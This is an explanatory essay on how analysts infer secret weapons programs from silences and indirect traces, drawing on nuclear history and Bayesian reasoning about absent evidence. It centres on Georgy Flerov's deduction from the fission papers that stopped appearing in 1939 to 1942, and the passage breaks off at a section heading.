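# Inferring secret weapons programs from absences and indirect traces

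## Hidden programs and the traces they leave

In a secret weapons program, a government develops or builds weapons while hiding the effort from its rivals, international inspectors and often most of its own officials. Outsiders seldom see such a program directly, but they can see the changes a large one causes around it. Professors leave their posts without telling anyone where they are going, a factory orders more of some metal than its known products could use, or a journal that used to print a paper a month on some subject stops printing any. Intelligence agencies have long used such changes to infer hidden programs, and most of the experience with this method concerns nuclear weapons. The same reasoning might also help with watching AI developers that stop publishing, or with finding AI projects that are entirely hidden.

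Evidence of a secret program can be a silence or an indirect trace. A silence is the absence of something an observer would normally expect, such as papers on a topic or a scientist's public appearances. An indirect trace is an observable side effect that does not show the program itself, such as a purchase, a move or a vacancy notice. A surprise party produces both. If a family argues every year about how to spend a birthday, and this year nobody has brought it up, that is a silence. A bakery receipt for a cake for thirty people is an indirect trace. An investigator can examine a trace, for example by asking the bakery who ordered the cake, but a silence is evidence only if the observer's expectation was correct.

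### Why a large program is hard to hide

A secret program usually takes the resources it uses from places in plain view. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bombs of the Second World War, shows how large those resources can be. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to show that the payroll peaked at 125,310 people, some 22 months after the project had been little more than an idea on paper. Because workers who quit or were fired kept being replaced, he estimates that about half a million people, or one American in every 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. It cost $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the whole war. Physicists were a small fraction of the workforce, which consisted mostly of construction crews and plant operators. Los Alamos, the laboratory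 that designed the bomb, and its associated operations had a couple of thousand people at most.

Wartime America is an extreme case, and a later program can be much smaller. South Africa built six bombs with a secret workforce of about 1,000, and no more than 300 at any one time, according to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. Thousands more probably worked in the uranium mines and processing plants that South Africa did not keep secret. The National Academies' panel estimated that a fully hidden program in a country that already knows how to make weapons would need at least several hundred people. They would need rare skills, their colleagues would notice that they had gone, and any one of them might expose the program by talking.

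Hiding the program takes resources too. In *Long-Term Deception*, a study of how Germany secretly rebuilt its air force between the world wars, Gordon (2018) points out that someone must draw up false budgets, invent job descriptions and keep offices telling the same story. More people then know the secret, and some organisation is usually needed to manage them. An outsider may detect this even when the weapons work itself stays hidden.

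Storing finished weapons leaves fewer traces than making them. The National Academies note that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, with few staff and little traffic. An observer who arrives after the factories have closed therefore has much less evidence than one who was watching while they ran.

### What a nuclear program has to do

Most of the known cases are nuclear, and understanding them requires some physics. Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, typically after a neutron strikes it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and with enough suitable material in one place this becomes a chain reaction. Getting that material is the hard part. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which will not sustain an explosive chain reaction. The useful form, uranium-235, makes up less than 1 percent, as Oak Ridge National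 Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* explains in its account of the wartime work.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, which is needed for reactor fuel and, at high levels, for bombs. In an example from the National Academies, a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. Enriching it to 90 percent produces 4 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium and 996 kilograms of leftovers, which still contain nearly half of the uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first bomb. At this rate, producing that much takes more than six tonnes of natural uranium.

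The other way is to use plutonium, which a country has to manufacture. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* describes the two steps. Operators irradiate uranium-238 in a reactor, which converts part of it into plutonium-239. They then chemically separate the plutonium from the remaining uranium and the radioactive by-products, which is called reprocessing.

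These routes leave very different traces. The National Academies estimate that a reactor producing enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites could pick that up. Reprocessing then releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap because it hardly reacts with anything. An IAEA study group calculated that air samplers could detect it more than 100 kilometres downwind of even a small plant.

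Enrichment used to be just as conspicuous, because the older method, gaseous diffusion, needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. But a plant using gas centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium from the heavier) could produce the same ten bombs' worth with roughly 10,000 machines on 10,000 square metres of floor, drawing about 300 kilowatts. Many ordinary commercial buildings are that big and use that much power. Centrifuge plants also leak very little. The IAEA group estimated that a plant making one bomb's worth a year would release one gram of enriched uranium or less. It judged that 26 sampling stations would have a good chance of detecting a reprocessing plant across the most likely parts of a million square kilometres of the Middle East, but would cover only a tiny fraction of that area for centrifuge plants.

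Sensors alone will not establish whether a state has a secret weapons program if it chose its route with concealment in mind. A 2016 review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system, and attributed this to cost, detector limits, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals. These problems are a large part of why evidence from people and documents matters, since even a centrifuge plant that looks like a warehouse needs engineers and imported parts.

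### Where to look

There are four main places: publications, people, purchases and hiring, and official totals.

*A Summary of Indicators of Nth Country Weapon Development Programs* (Dougherty, 1978), compiled at Los Alamos, is a checklist for judging whether a country has started work on a bomb. Its short section on personnel includes a sudden drop in papers by top scientists, their move to undisclosed places, and the recall of trained scientists from abroad. Anyone who reads the journals can find the drop in papers, but a former student or conference organiser is more likely to notice the moves.

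Purchases and hiring have the advantage of always involving a second party. A government can order its own scientists to keep quiet, but it has less control over a foreign supplier who remembers an odd order, and it can't recruit through a vacancy notice unless potential applicants can read it.

If the parts a government declares do not add up to an official total, such as a defence budget or a country's electricity output or uranium production, something is missing from the list. But the total may also be false. For 1936, Gordon contrasts a published German budget of about 340 million reichsmarks with a secret one of over 3 billion, both compiled by the same office. Anyone who checked the public figures against one another would have been comparing parts of the same deception.

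### Baselines, innocent explanations and two kinds of error

None of this evidence means much without a baseline, the normal level and variation of an activity, against which to judge a change. The variation matters as much as the level. A year without papers is unremarkable for a chemist who published two, five, none and four in the previous four years, but worth investigating for one who published four every year for a decade.

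An analyst who compares a plant's electricity use with the wrong baseline can miss a huge plant or overestimate its size. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who headed the Manhattan District, later claimed that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, calculated from the records that the share was about 0.9 percent in August 1945, the month of heaviest use. He suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, because the full capacity of the Oak Ridge supply was just over 12 percent of that system. A foreign analyst with only the national figures would have been looking for a change of under 1 percent in the middle of a war, whereas the regional figures would have left an eighth of the supply to account for.

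Even a real change may have an innocent explanation, a cause other than a hidden program. Scientists stop publishing because they retire, fall ill, become deans, lose their funding or lose interest in the subject. Physical traces can be ambiguous too. *Uranium Signatures*, a technical guide on the GlobalSecurity site, classes waste heat as a nonspecific signature, useful for telling when a known plant starts up or shuts down but not enough to identify an unknown one. A warm river, for example, shows that something large is running upstream, but that could well be a steelworks rather than a weapons plant.

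Analysts can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is concluding that a program exists when it does not. A miss is failing to detect a program that exists, or failing to detect most of it. In the second kind of miss, which is common, analysts know that a program exists but not how big it is. Gordon recalls in *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) that American officials claimed in January 1991 to have dealt a crippling blow to a small Iraqi nuclear program, but it later emerged that the program was not small and had not been crippled.

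An analyst who raises the alarm at every dip in a publication count will miss very few secret programs but will be wrong most of the time. Waiting for conclusive evidence, such as a photograph of the bomb, avoids false alarms but makes the warning too late. Signal detection theory, which McClelland applies to intelligence work in a collection from the National Academies, distinguishes how well analysts can tell countries with secret programs from those without, and the rule they use to decide when to raise the alarm. Changing the rule only trades missed programs for false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, analysts need better evidence or a better understanding of the evidence they have.

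### When secrecy shows and when it does not

Secrecy can itself be a trace, because taking something out of public view leaves a gap. Gordon reports that in 1932 the German defence ministry classified its lists of officers for the first time, since they would have revealed more officers than the peace treaty allowed. A foreign attaché who had read the lists every year could not have known the new number, but he could have noticed that the ministry had started hiding it. The wartime towns at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, reached 75,000 and 50,000 people, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*. Neither was on the map, though anyone who drove past could see that a town was there. In the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, Bill Wilcox, who later worked at Oak Ridge, recalls asking in his job interview what he would be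 doing and learning only that it was secret. Even an applicant who turned the job down would have known that. The best-known inference of this kind is that of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who suspected an American bomb project because papers on fission had stopped appearing.

A careful concealer keeps producing the records that people expect to see. When the aircraft maker Anthony Fokker smuggled his fighters out of Germany after the First World War, he left a handful of airframes for the Allied inspectors to find, so that nobody would suspect he had removed the rest. Continued scientific publication can help hide a program in the same way. Dougherty's checklist treats a sudden stop in publication as a warning sign, but Dougherty also expected scientists in a nuclear program to go on publishing some of their work. Together, these two points mean that a complete stop is more likely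 to expose a hasty or clumsy concealer than a patient one, and that a steady flow of papers is less reassuring than it looks. A steady flow is still somewhat reassuring, because the people able to write those papers are often the ones the program needs.

If silence counts as evidence of a program, and normal publishing counts as evidence of a cover for one, then no observation could ever count against the program's existence. Gordon comes close to this reasoning when he advises analysts who suspect a long deception to look for the office that coordinates it. If they find no such office, he writes, there may be no deception, or they may need to collect more information. Either is possible, but an analyst who always concludes that more information is needed will never clear anybody. Analysts can avoid this by deciding beforehand which findings would lower their suspicion.

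### The order of work

The steps below go in this order because the early ones are easy to bend once an answer is in view.

1. Ask what should be visible. Suppose that the program exists, at a given size and by a given route, and write down what it would need, where it would get it and which parts of that an outsider could see. Then do the same on the supposition that there is no program.
2. Set a baseline from earlier years, or from comparable countries and fields, before examining the period under suspicion.
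3. Look in all four places, and record what stayed normal as well as what changed.
4. Test innocent explanations. Each of them implies something else that one can check: a physicist who has retired will probably have had a farewell notice, and a topic that has gone out of fashion should be fading in other countries too.
5. Combine the evidence. A piece counts for as much as its likelihood ratio allows, that is, how probable it is if the program exists, divided by how probable it is if the program does not. Watch for one event that turns up twice, since a scientist who moves to a new job may stop publishing for that reason alone.
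6. State confidence, preferably as a number or a range, together with the size of program that could have escaped the search and the finding that would change the judgment.

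## The fission papers that stopped appearing, 1939 to 1942

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving with an air reconnaissance squadron, looked through the American physics journals in a library at Voronezh and found nothing on uranium fission. He concluded that the Americans had deliberately stopped publishing and were working on a bomb. He was right, and his deduction is a good test of the method because historians know who stopped the papers and why, and can compare his conclusion with what Soviet spies were reporting in the same months.

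### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

The idea of withholding the papers came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Fission could drive a chain reaction only if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the subject secret, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi expected too few neutrons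 for a chain reaction.

Szilard then made his own inference from slight evidence, a telegram from Paris that a secretary at Columbia had opened by mistake. It said that Frédéric Joliot's experiments were secret, and Szilard assumed they were on fission. Joliot had not begun any fission experiments when the telegram's intended recipient left Paris, and Weart cannot say what it referred to. But Joliot had begun them by the time Szilard acted on his guess. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February that fission might make bombs possible, that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything.

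No cable came for weeks. Joliot's collaborator Lew Kowarski recalled that the French took this to mean the Americans had probably dropped the idea, so they published. The inference was wrong, because Szilard was still pressing his colleagues to agree. The French also had a letter from Fermi, written two days after Szilard's, in which he described his own fission work without mentioning secrecy.

The first French paper, in mid-March, showed that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to wait. On 31 March the group cabled Paris with a proposal. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals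 would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival team in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot refused to withhold publication. He believed in open science and expected industrial nuclear power much sooner than a bomb. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money to continue. The French also did not expect everyone to keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, and an erroneous American news release had convinced them that the main facts were already public. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously.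 George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. Official research followed in both countries.

Weart records many objections to Szilard's scheme, including that manuscripts would leak and that the Germans surely understood fission already. Nobody seems to have objected that foreign physicists who read the journals could learn something from a sudden halt in publication.

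A halt in fission papers could be informative because the subject had become so busy in 1939 that readers of the journals had a high baseline to compare it with. Fermi supposed in February 1939 that every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that it was common knowledge that year that a bomb had come closer, although most nuclear physicists thought that building one would fall to the next generation.

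### How the American journals went quiet

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain began withholding papers on fission and anything else remotely military. Readers could infer little about any one subject from a silence that broad. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, went on publishing.

The American government left the matter to the physicists. It had set up a uranium committee after Szilard and Albert Einstein intervened, but the committee did almost nothing. At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review*, in February, to hold his paper concluding that a nuclear reactor could probably be built. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his thesis, which was already in proof.

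The next result, Anderson and Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, was more important because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but complied when George Pegram, the group's administrative patron, made the same request. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication too.

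One paper was still published on 15 June, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in the process Turner had predicted, but they had not seen the connection with fission. Other physicists had, and some as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was already working on a remedy. Around the beginning of June he had become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post, released those it thought harmless and restricted the rest to a limited number of researchers. To reassure authors, Breit said he expected every paper to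 be published eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of its author's public spirit. Those dates also help anyone who later studies the gap in publication to distinguish research that had stopped from research that had continued unpublished.

Physicists alone imposed the censorship, which was nearly complete within a few weeks, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war. A foreign reader who noticed it in the summer of 1940 and inferred a large government bomb project would have been wrong, because the official committee was still nearly idle. At that stage the silence reflected only some American physicists' fear of what fission might lead to. By the time Flerov read the journals, there was also a bomb program.

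The silence revealed little to German physicists, who had known since 1939 that chain reactions mattered, but it deprived them of Fermi's figure for carbon. They wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Soviet physicists did not seriously consider carbon at first. Breit's censorship hid the most useful results quite well, but anyone with a run of the *Physical Review* could see that papers had stopped appearing.

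### What Flerov noticed

Flerov had a personal reason to look for that gap. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck, a process called spontaneous fission. The *Physical Review* had printed their report, and he wanted to know what other physicists thought of it.

Flerov's recollections appear in JINR's *Учёные ОИЯИ в Великой Отечественной войне*, a lecture on the wartime lives of scientists from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, where he later ran a laboratory. On a short visit to Kazan in December 1941, he had time for only a brief look through the English-language journals and found no mention of spontaneous fission. A few months later he could search more thoroughly at Voronezh, where the evacuated university had left behind its library, including recent American journals. He still found no responses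 to his discovery, and no articles on uranium fission of any kind by British or French scientists, whose countries had gone to war in 1939, or by Americans.

That comparison between countries is the best part of his reasoning. Wartime secrecy could explain the absence of British and French papers even if neither country was working on a bomb. But the United States was at peace until December 1941, so that did not explain the absence of papers from American issues printed before then. Postal disruption could not explain it either, since the journals had arrived.

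The lack of replies added less to Flerov's evidence than he seems to have thought. Any American comment on spontaneous fission would have been a fission paper, which the editors would have sent to Breit, so the missing replies and the missing papers had the same cause. A lack of response is also weak evidence on its own, since most papers get little notice and this one was a report by two young researchers abroad. Still, according to Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet project's later director, the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. Ptak, a bookseller who writes on the history of science, relays this remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York, so it is indirect evidence.

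American nuclear physicists might have stopped publishing because they had moved to other war work, and this was the innocent explanation that most needed testing. Flerov had seen the same thing happen in the Soviet Union. After the German invasion, his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, decided that nuclear physics was too remote from the war and went to help protect warships from magnetic mines. Soviet fission research largely stopped. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 could therefore have inferred a secret Soviet bomb project when there was none.

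Flerov could have checked this in the same library by looking at whether the Americans who wrote on fission in 1939 were now publishing on other subjects, and whether papers in other branches of physics had declined as much. In the recollections that JINR quotes, he mentions countries but no individual authors, and he describes no comparison with other branches of physics. He may also have remembered the evidence as clearer than it was. He said that the latest issues contained no fission articles, but Breit's committee did let some papers through. Perhaps these were too few or too marginal for him to notice.

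Later retellings simplify the story further. In a popular account, the Linda Hall Library calls the deduction almost "Holmesian" and says Flerov searched *Physical Review Letters*, a journal that did not exist until 1958.

### The letters to Kurchatov, Kaftanov and Stalin

Flerov was already campaigning before he read the journals at Voronezh, so the missing papers can only partly explain his campaign. As a cadet at the air force academy in Yoshkar-Ola, he calculated chain reactions in a freezing reading room in his free hours. According to JINR, he first wrote to Stalin in November 1941. On 20 December he presented his case to a small meeting of the Academy of Sciences in Kazan that included Abram Ioffe and Pyotr Kapitsa, two of the country's most senior physicists. They told him that the matter was serious but the work would take far more people and money than the country could spare. He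 recalled that he expected at the time that if anyone built the bomb, it would be the Germans rather than the Americans or the British.

He also wrote to Kurchatov, who did not reply. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes pages of calculations on a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons, together with a sketch of a gun-type bomb, in which one piece of uranium is fired into another. The physics and the design were both good, and the design resembles that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

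Flerov sent another letter to Sergei Kaftanov, who handled science for the State Defence Committee, the body through which Stalin ran the war. In its best-known passage, Flerov argued that the first state with a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world, and that the Soviet Union could make up for half a year of idleness only by resuming the work on a larger scale than before. Kaftanov later confirmed receiving the letter. In September 1942 he and Ioffe proposed to the Committee that the research restart, so Flerov most plausibly influenced the decision through Kaftanov.

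Flerov's famous letter to Stalin of April 1942 is poorly documented. It called for a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the bomb existed there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work. The museum considers it unclear whether Stalin saw it. The originals of both letters to Stalin are lost. A draft of the second survives, but nothing remains of the first, which JINR nevertheless calls more intuitive than informative. In late 1988 Flerov reconstructed the second letter from memory and gave the place of writing as Yoshkar-Ola, but he had left that town at the end of 1941, before his visit to the Voronezh library. Either he misremembered the place or the order of events was less simple than in the usual account, where he reads the journals, raises the alarm and then writes to Stalin.

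### What Moscow already knew

Soviet physicists had learned from the open literature, without any clue from missing papers, that a uranium bomb might be possible. In a letter to the defence commissar in February 1941, Victor Maslov of the physics institute in Kharkov cited numerous recent papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction. He thought it would very probably serve as an explosive, said that he and his colleagues had devised a centrifuge method for enriching it, and asked for a special laboratory. Leading scientists in Moscow had strongly criticised the idea, and the government still lacked a reason to pay for a bomb.

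Much of that reason came from spies. According to the Russian site Military Review, Soviet leaders knew about the British and American work by the autumn of 1941 at the latest, before Flerov went to Voronezh and possibly before he wrote any of his letters. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had himself looked for signs of a German bomb by checking where German scientists were, gives the fullest account of what the Soviets had. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books, he describes how Soviet intelligence obtained the Maud Report, in which a committee of scientists told the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible. Holloway thinks the source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited from Cambridge. Moscow also had intelligence about a German project.

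The Maud Report was much better evidence than the missing articles. The silence could show that Americans regarded fission as sensitive, but the report gave a scientific committee's judgment that a bomb could be built. The silence was harder to fake, though. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the documents from England might be a plant. One office could forge a report, whereas faking a gap in the American journals would have meant persuading dozens of physicists to stop publishing. Peierls does not report that anyone in Moscow used the journals to check the documents. The officials who consulted Soviet scientists in 1942 did not tell them about the intelligence, so nobody outside a very small circle could have compared the journals with the documents.

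The State Defence Committee issued its first order on uranium work on 28 September 1942. In October, Stalin and Beria chose Kurchatov to lead the project, and a further decree followed on 11 February 1943. Flerov had been writing letters for almost a year by the time of the first order, and intelligence had been arriving for about as long, so the dates alone do not show whether the letters or the intelligence mattered more.

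Peierls, summarizing Holloway, writes that the silence made Flerov more determined and that Flerov was right about what it meant, but that it is unclear whether his letter would have made any difference by itself. That seems fair. The archivists' summary attached to a September 1944 letter from Kurchatov to Beria says that Stalin started a small program after prodding from both his own scientists and intelligence reports. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway (1996) describes a bitter dispute among Russians between those who stress the scientists' role and those who stress the spies', with Russia's reputation for original science at stake. The story of a young officer who works out the American secret in a provincial library appeals strongly to the first group, which is a reason to be careful with its stronger versions.

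Neither Flerov nor the spies got the Soviet Union to make a large effort during the war. Kurchatov complained to Beria in that same letter of 1944 that the state of the work was still completely unsatisfactory, while other countries had gathered scientific and engineering power on a scale the world had never seen. Stalin ordered a crash program only in August 1945, after the Americans dropped the bomb on Hiroshima.

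## How much a silence can prove

Flerov was right about the American bomb, but people sometimes reach correct conclusions from weak evidence. How strongly the missing papers supported his conclusion depends on how likely American journals were to stop publishing such papers if there was a bomb program, and how likely they were to stop if there wasn't. Bayes' rule shows how much estimates of these probabilities should change a person's opinion.

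### Bayes' rule and a worked example

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) describes a card player who glimpses her neighbour's card and sees only that it is red. The glimpse raises the chance that the card is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, because only half the cards in the pack are red.

Odds give the same answer in a form that suits evidence better. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the ace of hearts starts at 1:51. Under Bayes' rule:

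odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The ace of hearts is certain to be red, and so are 25 of the other 51 cards, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 25/51, or 51/25. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:51 by this ratio gives odds of 1:25, which is again a probability of 1 in 26.

Suppose an analyst thinks, before opening any journals, that a certain country has a 10 percent chance of having a secret bomb program. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its fission papers would stop if the program exists, and a 20 percent chance if it does not. She finds that they have stopped. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent.

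Among 1,000 such countries, 100 would have bomb programs, and 80 of those would go quiet. Of the 900 without programs, 180 would also go quiet, so only 80 of the 260 quiet countries would have programs. A program makes silence four times as likely, but most quiet countries still don't have one because countries without programs are so much more common.

Suppose the analyst then learns that the country's physicists have gone to work on radar. That could empty the journals even without a bomb program, so she raises the probability of silence without one to 60 percent. The ratio falls to 80/60, and her estimate that a program exists falls to about 13 percent. The journals are just as empty, but they now give her little reason for suspicion. If the papers had kept appearing normally, the ratio under her original assumptions would have been 20/80, and the probability of a program would have dropped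 to about 3 percent.

| What she finds | Probability if there is a program | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Silence, with physicists working on radar | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 13% |
| Normal record | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 3% |
| Normal record, with physicists working on radar | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |

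The 80 percent is the probability of silence given a program, but the analyst wants the probability of a program given silence. To make a program as likely as not, the silence would have to multiply her odds by nine, which would require that fewer than 9 percent of countries without a program go quiet. The starting probability matters just as much. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises a probability of 1 percent to only about 4 percent, but it raises 50 percent to 80 percent.

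### When silence is normal

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If a country has never published anything on fission, its journals will almost certainly contain no fission papers this year either, with or without a program, so the analyst learns nothing from their absence. Econlib's *Silent Signals* (2006) illustrates this with a maths exam. A student who leaves a question blank probably doesn't know the answer, but failing to mention Tolstoy doesn't reveal ignorance of him, because bringing him up would take time and earn no marks.

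The same post proposes that silence is informative if, on average, people who know something are better off speaking and people who don't are better off keeping quiet. Scientists usually meet this condition because they build their careers on published results, so if nobody has published a measurement, probably nobody has made it. This inference fails when scientists keep their results secret, as Fermi did with his figure for carbon in 1940.

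Madsen and Yousefi built a Bayesian model of when failing to deny an unflattering claim is evidence that the claim is true, and they suggest that such silences often reflect the source's conflicting motives. A government facing accusations about a bomb may want to deny them but also want to avoid discussing its armed forces at all. If it declines to comment on every question about weapons, its refusal to answer this one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

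### From missing papers to a program, and from missing signs to none

In the worked example, the analyst took missing papers as evidence that a program existed. In other cases, analysts search for signs of a program, such as unusual imports or a guarded building with no stated purpose, find none, and conclude that there probably isn't one.

Bayes' rule covers both inferences, but the analyst has to get her expectations from different places. She can judge whether missing papers are odd by counting in the journals of earlier years how often scientists publish when there is no program. For missing signs, she needs to know how visible secret programs are, and she can learn that only from discovered programs. These are likely to have been the more visible ones, so she will tend to overestimate her chance of spotting a program and find an empty search more reassuring than she should.

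In "Silver Blaze", a story about a racehorse that disappears from its stable at night, Sherlock Holmes draws two inferences from one silence. Because the stable's dog did not bark, he concludes that no stranger came, and therefore that somebody the dog knew took the horse. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, points out that Holmes leaves much unchecked. The dog may have been asleep, or someone may have drugged it along with the stable boy, or fed it to keep it quiet. The witnesses may have been inattentive or lying. Holmes even infers the silence itself, because nobody has mentioned a bark. An intelligence analyst is often in the same position. If she has no reports of physicists leaving a university, either none have left or nobody there is reporting.

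### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a common objection to concluding that something doesn't exist because nobody has found it. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, said this about Iraqi weapons in June 2002. The astronomer Carl Sagan said it about intelligent life on other planets.

Taken literally, the slogan is false whenever somebody has made a real search. Stephens gives a short proof. If a sign is more probable with a program than without one, then not finding it is more probable without a program than with one, because the probabilities of finding it and not finding it add up to 1. So finding nothing must lower the probability of a program, at least a little. The proof also requires that the searcher was not already certain and that she takes into account everything else she knows.

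She also has to look. Someone who never checks the snow around his cabin for bear tracks will see none whether or not a bear came by. Strevens (2008, *Objective Evidence and Absence*) likewise sets aside the case of a fossil-hunting expedition that finds nothing because its truck broke down on the way. A satellite photograph that shows only cloud is a similar case, as is a library that stopped receiving the journal.

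An empty search can be strong or very weak evidence of absence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce the missing observation, according to an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose the probability that a plant exists is 10 percent, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they would have a 90 percent chance of finding a plant and they find nothing, the probability falls to about 1 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance of finding it, the probability falls only to about 9 percent.

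This helps explain why the slogan appeals to sensible people. According to Strevens, the philosopher Elliott Sober charitably takes it to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Stephens suggests that its defenders may instead mean that failing to find a thing doesn't prove with certainty that it doesn't exist, which is true. Or they may be thinking of badly designed drug trials, which may find no difference between a drug and a placebo only because they could not have detected one.

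For intelligence work, Sober's version is the most useful, because it leads directly to the question of how good the search was.

### What historians ask of an argument from silence

Historians have long had to decide whether an event happened from a document that does not mention it. Duncan sets out the conditions for concluding that it did not, which John Lange compiled in 1966 from older handbooks. A surviving document must leave the event out. Its author must have intended to list every event of that kind, and could not have overlooked this one if it had happened.

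Few of the sources in this report's cases would pass. An honest and complete list of army officers might, but a physics journal would not, because its editors print what authors choose to send them and don't try to record everything physicists do. However, Lange did not think an argument from silence had to be conclusive, since that standard would rule out many historical arguments that seem reasonable. He wanted a historian and a specialist in probability to work out a better standard together.

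Timothy McGrew later proposed a way to do this, which Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains and extends. The method multiplies three probabilities: that the author noticed the event if it happened, that he recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record survived and is known to historians if he made one. The product is a rough probability that historians would have the evidence if the event were real. With 90 percent at each step, the product is about 73 percent, and the silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50 to 79 percent. With 67 percent at each step, the silence raises it to less than 60 percent.

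A silence proves less when the argument depends on a longer chain of steps. Milstead applies the method to Walter Cassels, a Victorian writer who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels's evidence was that the church historian Eusebius, who used Papias's writings, does not report that Papias mentioned them. The argument assumes that if Papias had known these Gospels, he and Eusebius would each have noticed the fact and recorded it, and both records would have survived. If each of these six steps has a probability of 60 percent, the silence raises the probability that Cassels was right from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

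Reports about scientists can reach an analyst through similar chains. A student notices that a professor has gone and mentions it to someone with a contact at an embassy, and the contact's report reaches the analyst. If each of these three steps has a 60 percent chance of happening, the analyst gets the news about one time in five, so hearing nothing should be only slightly reassuring.

The everyday version of the argument is "I would have heard about it by now." Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, recalls telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard, but the fall had attracted relatively little coverage. Goldberg considers the same reasoning sound for a fan who takes the lack of news as a sign that a team has not yet traded its star player. Reporters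 follow the team closely and would publish a trade at once, and the fan reads what they write. People who know about a secret weapons program, however, are under orders not to tell reporters. An outsider can therefore say "I would have heard" only about a program so large or so carelessly run that it would probably have leaked, and only if the leak would have reached her.

### Where the numbers come from

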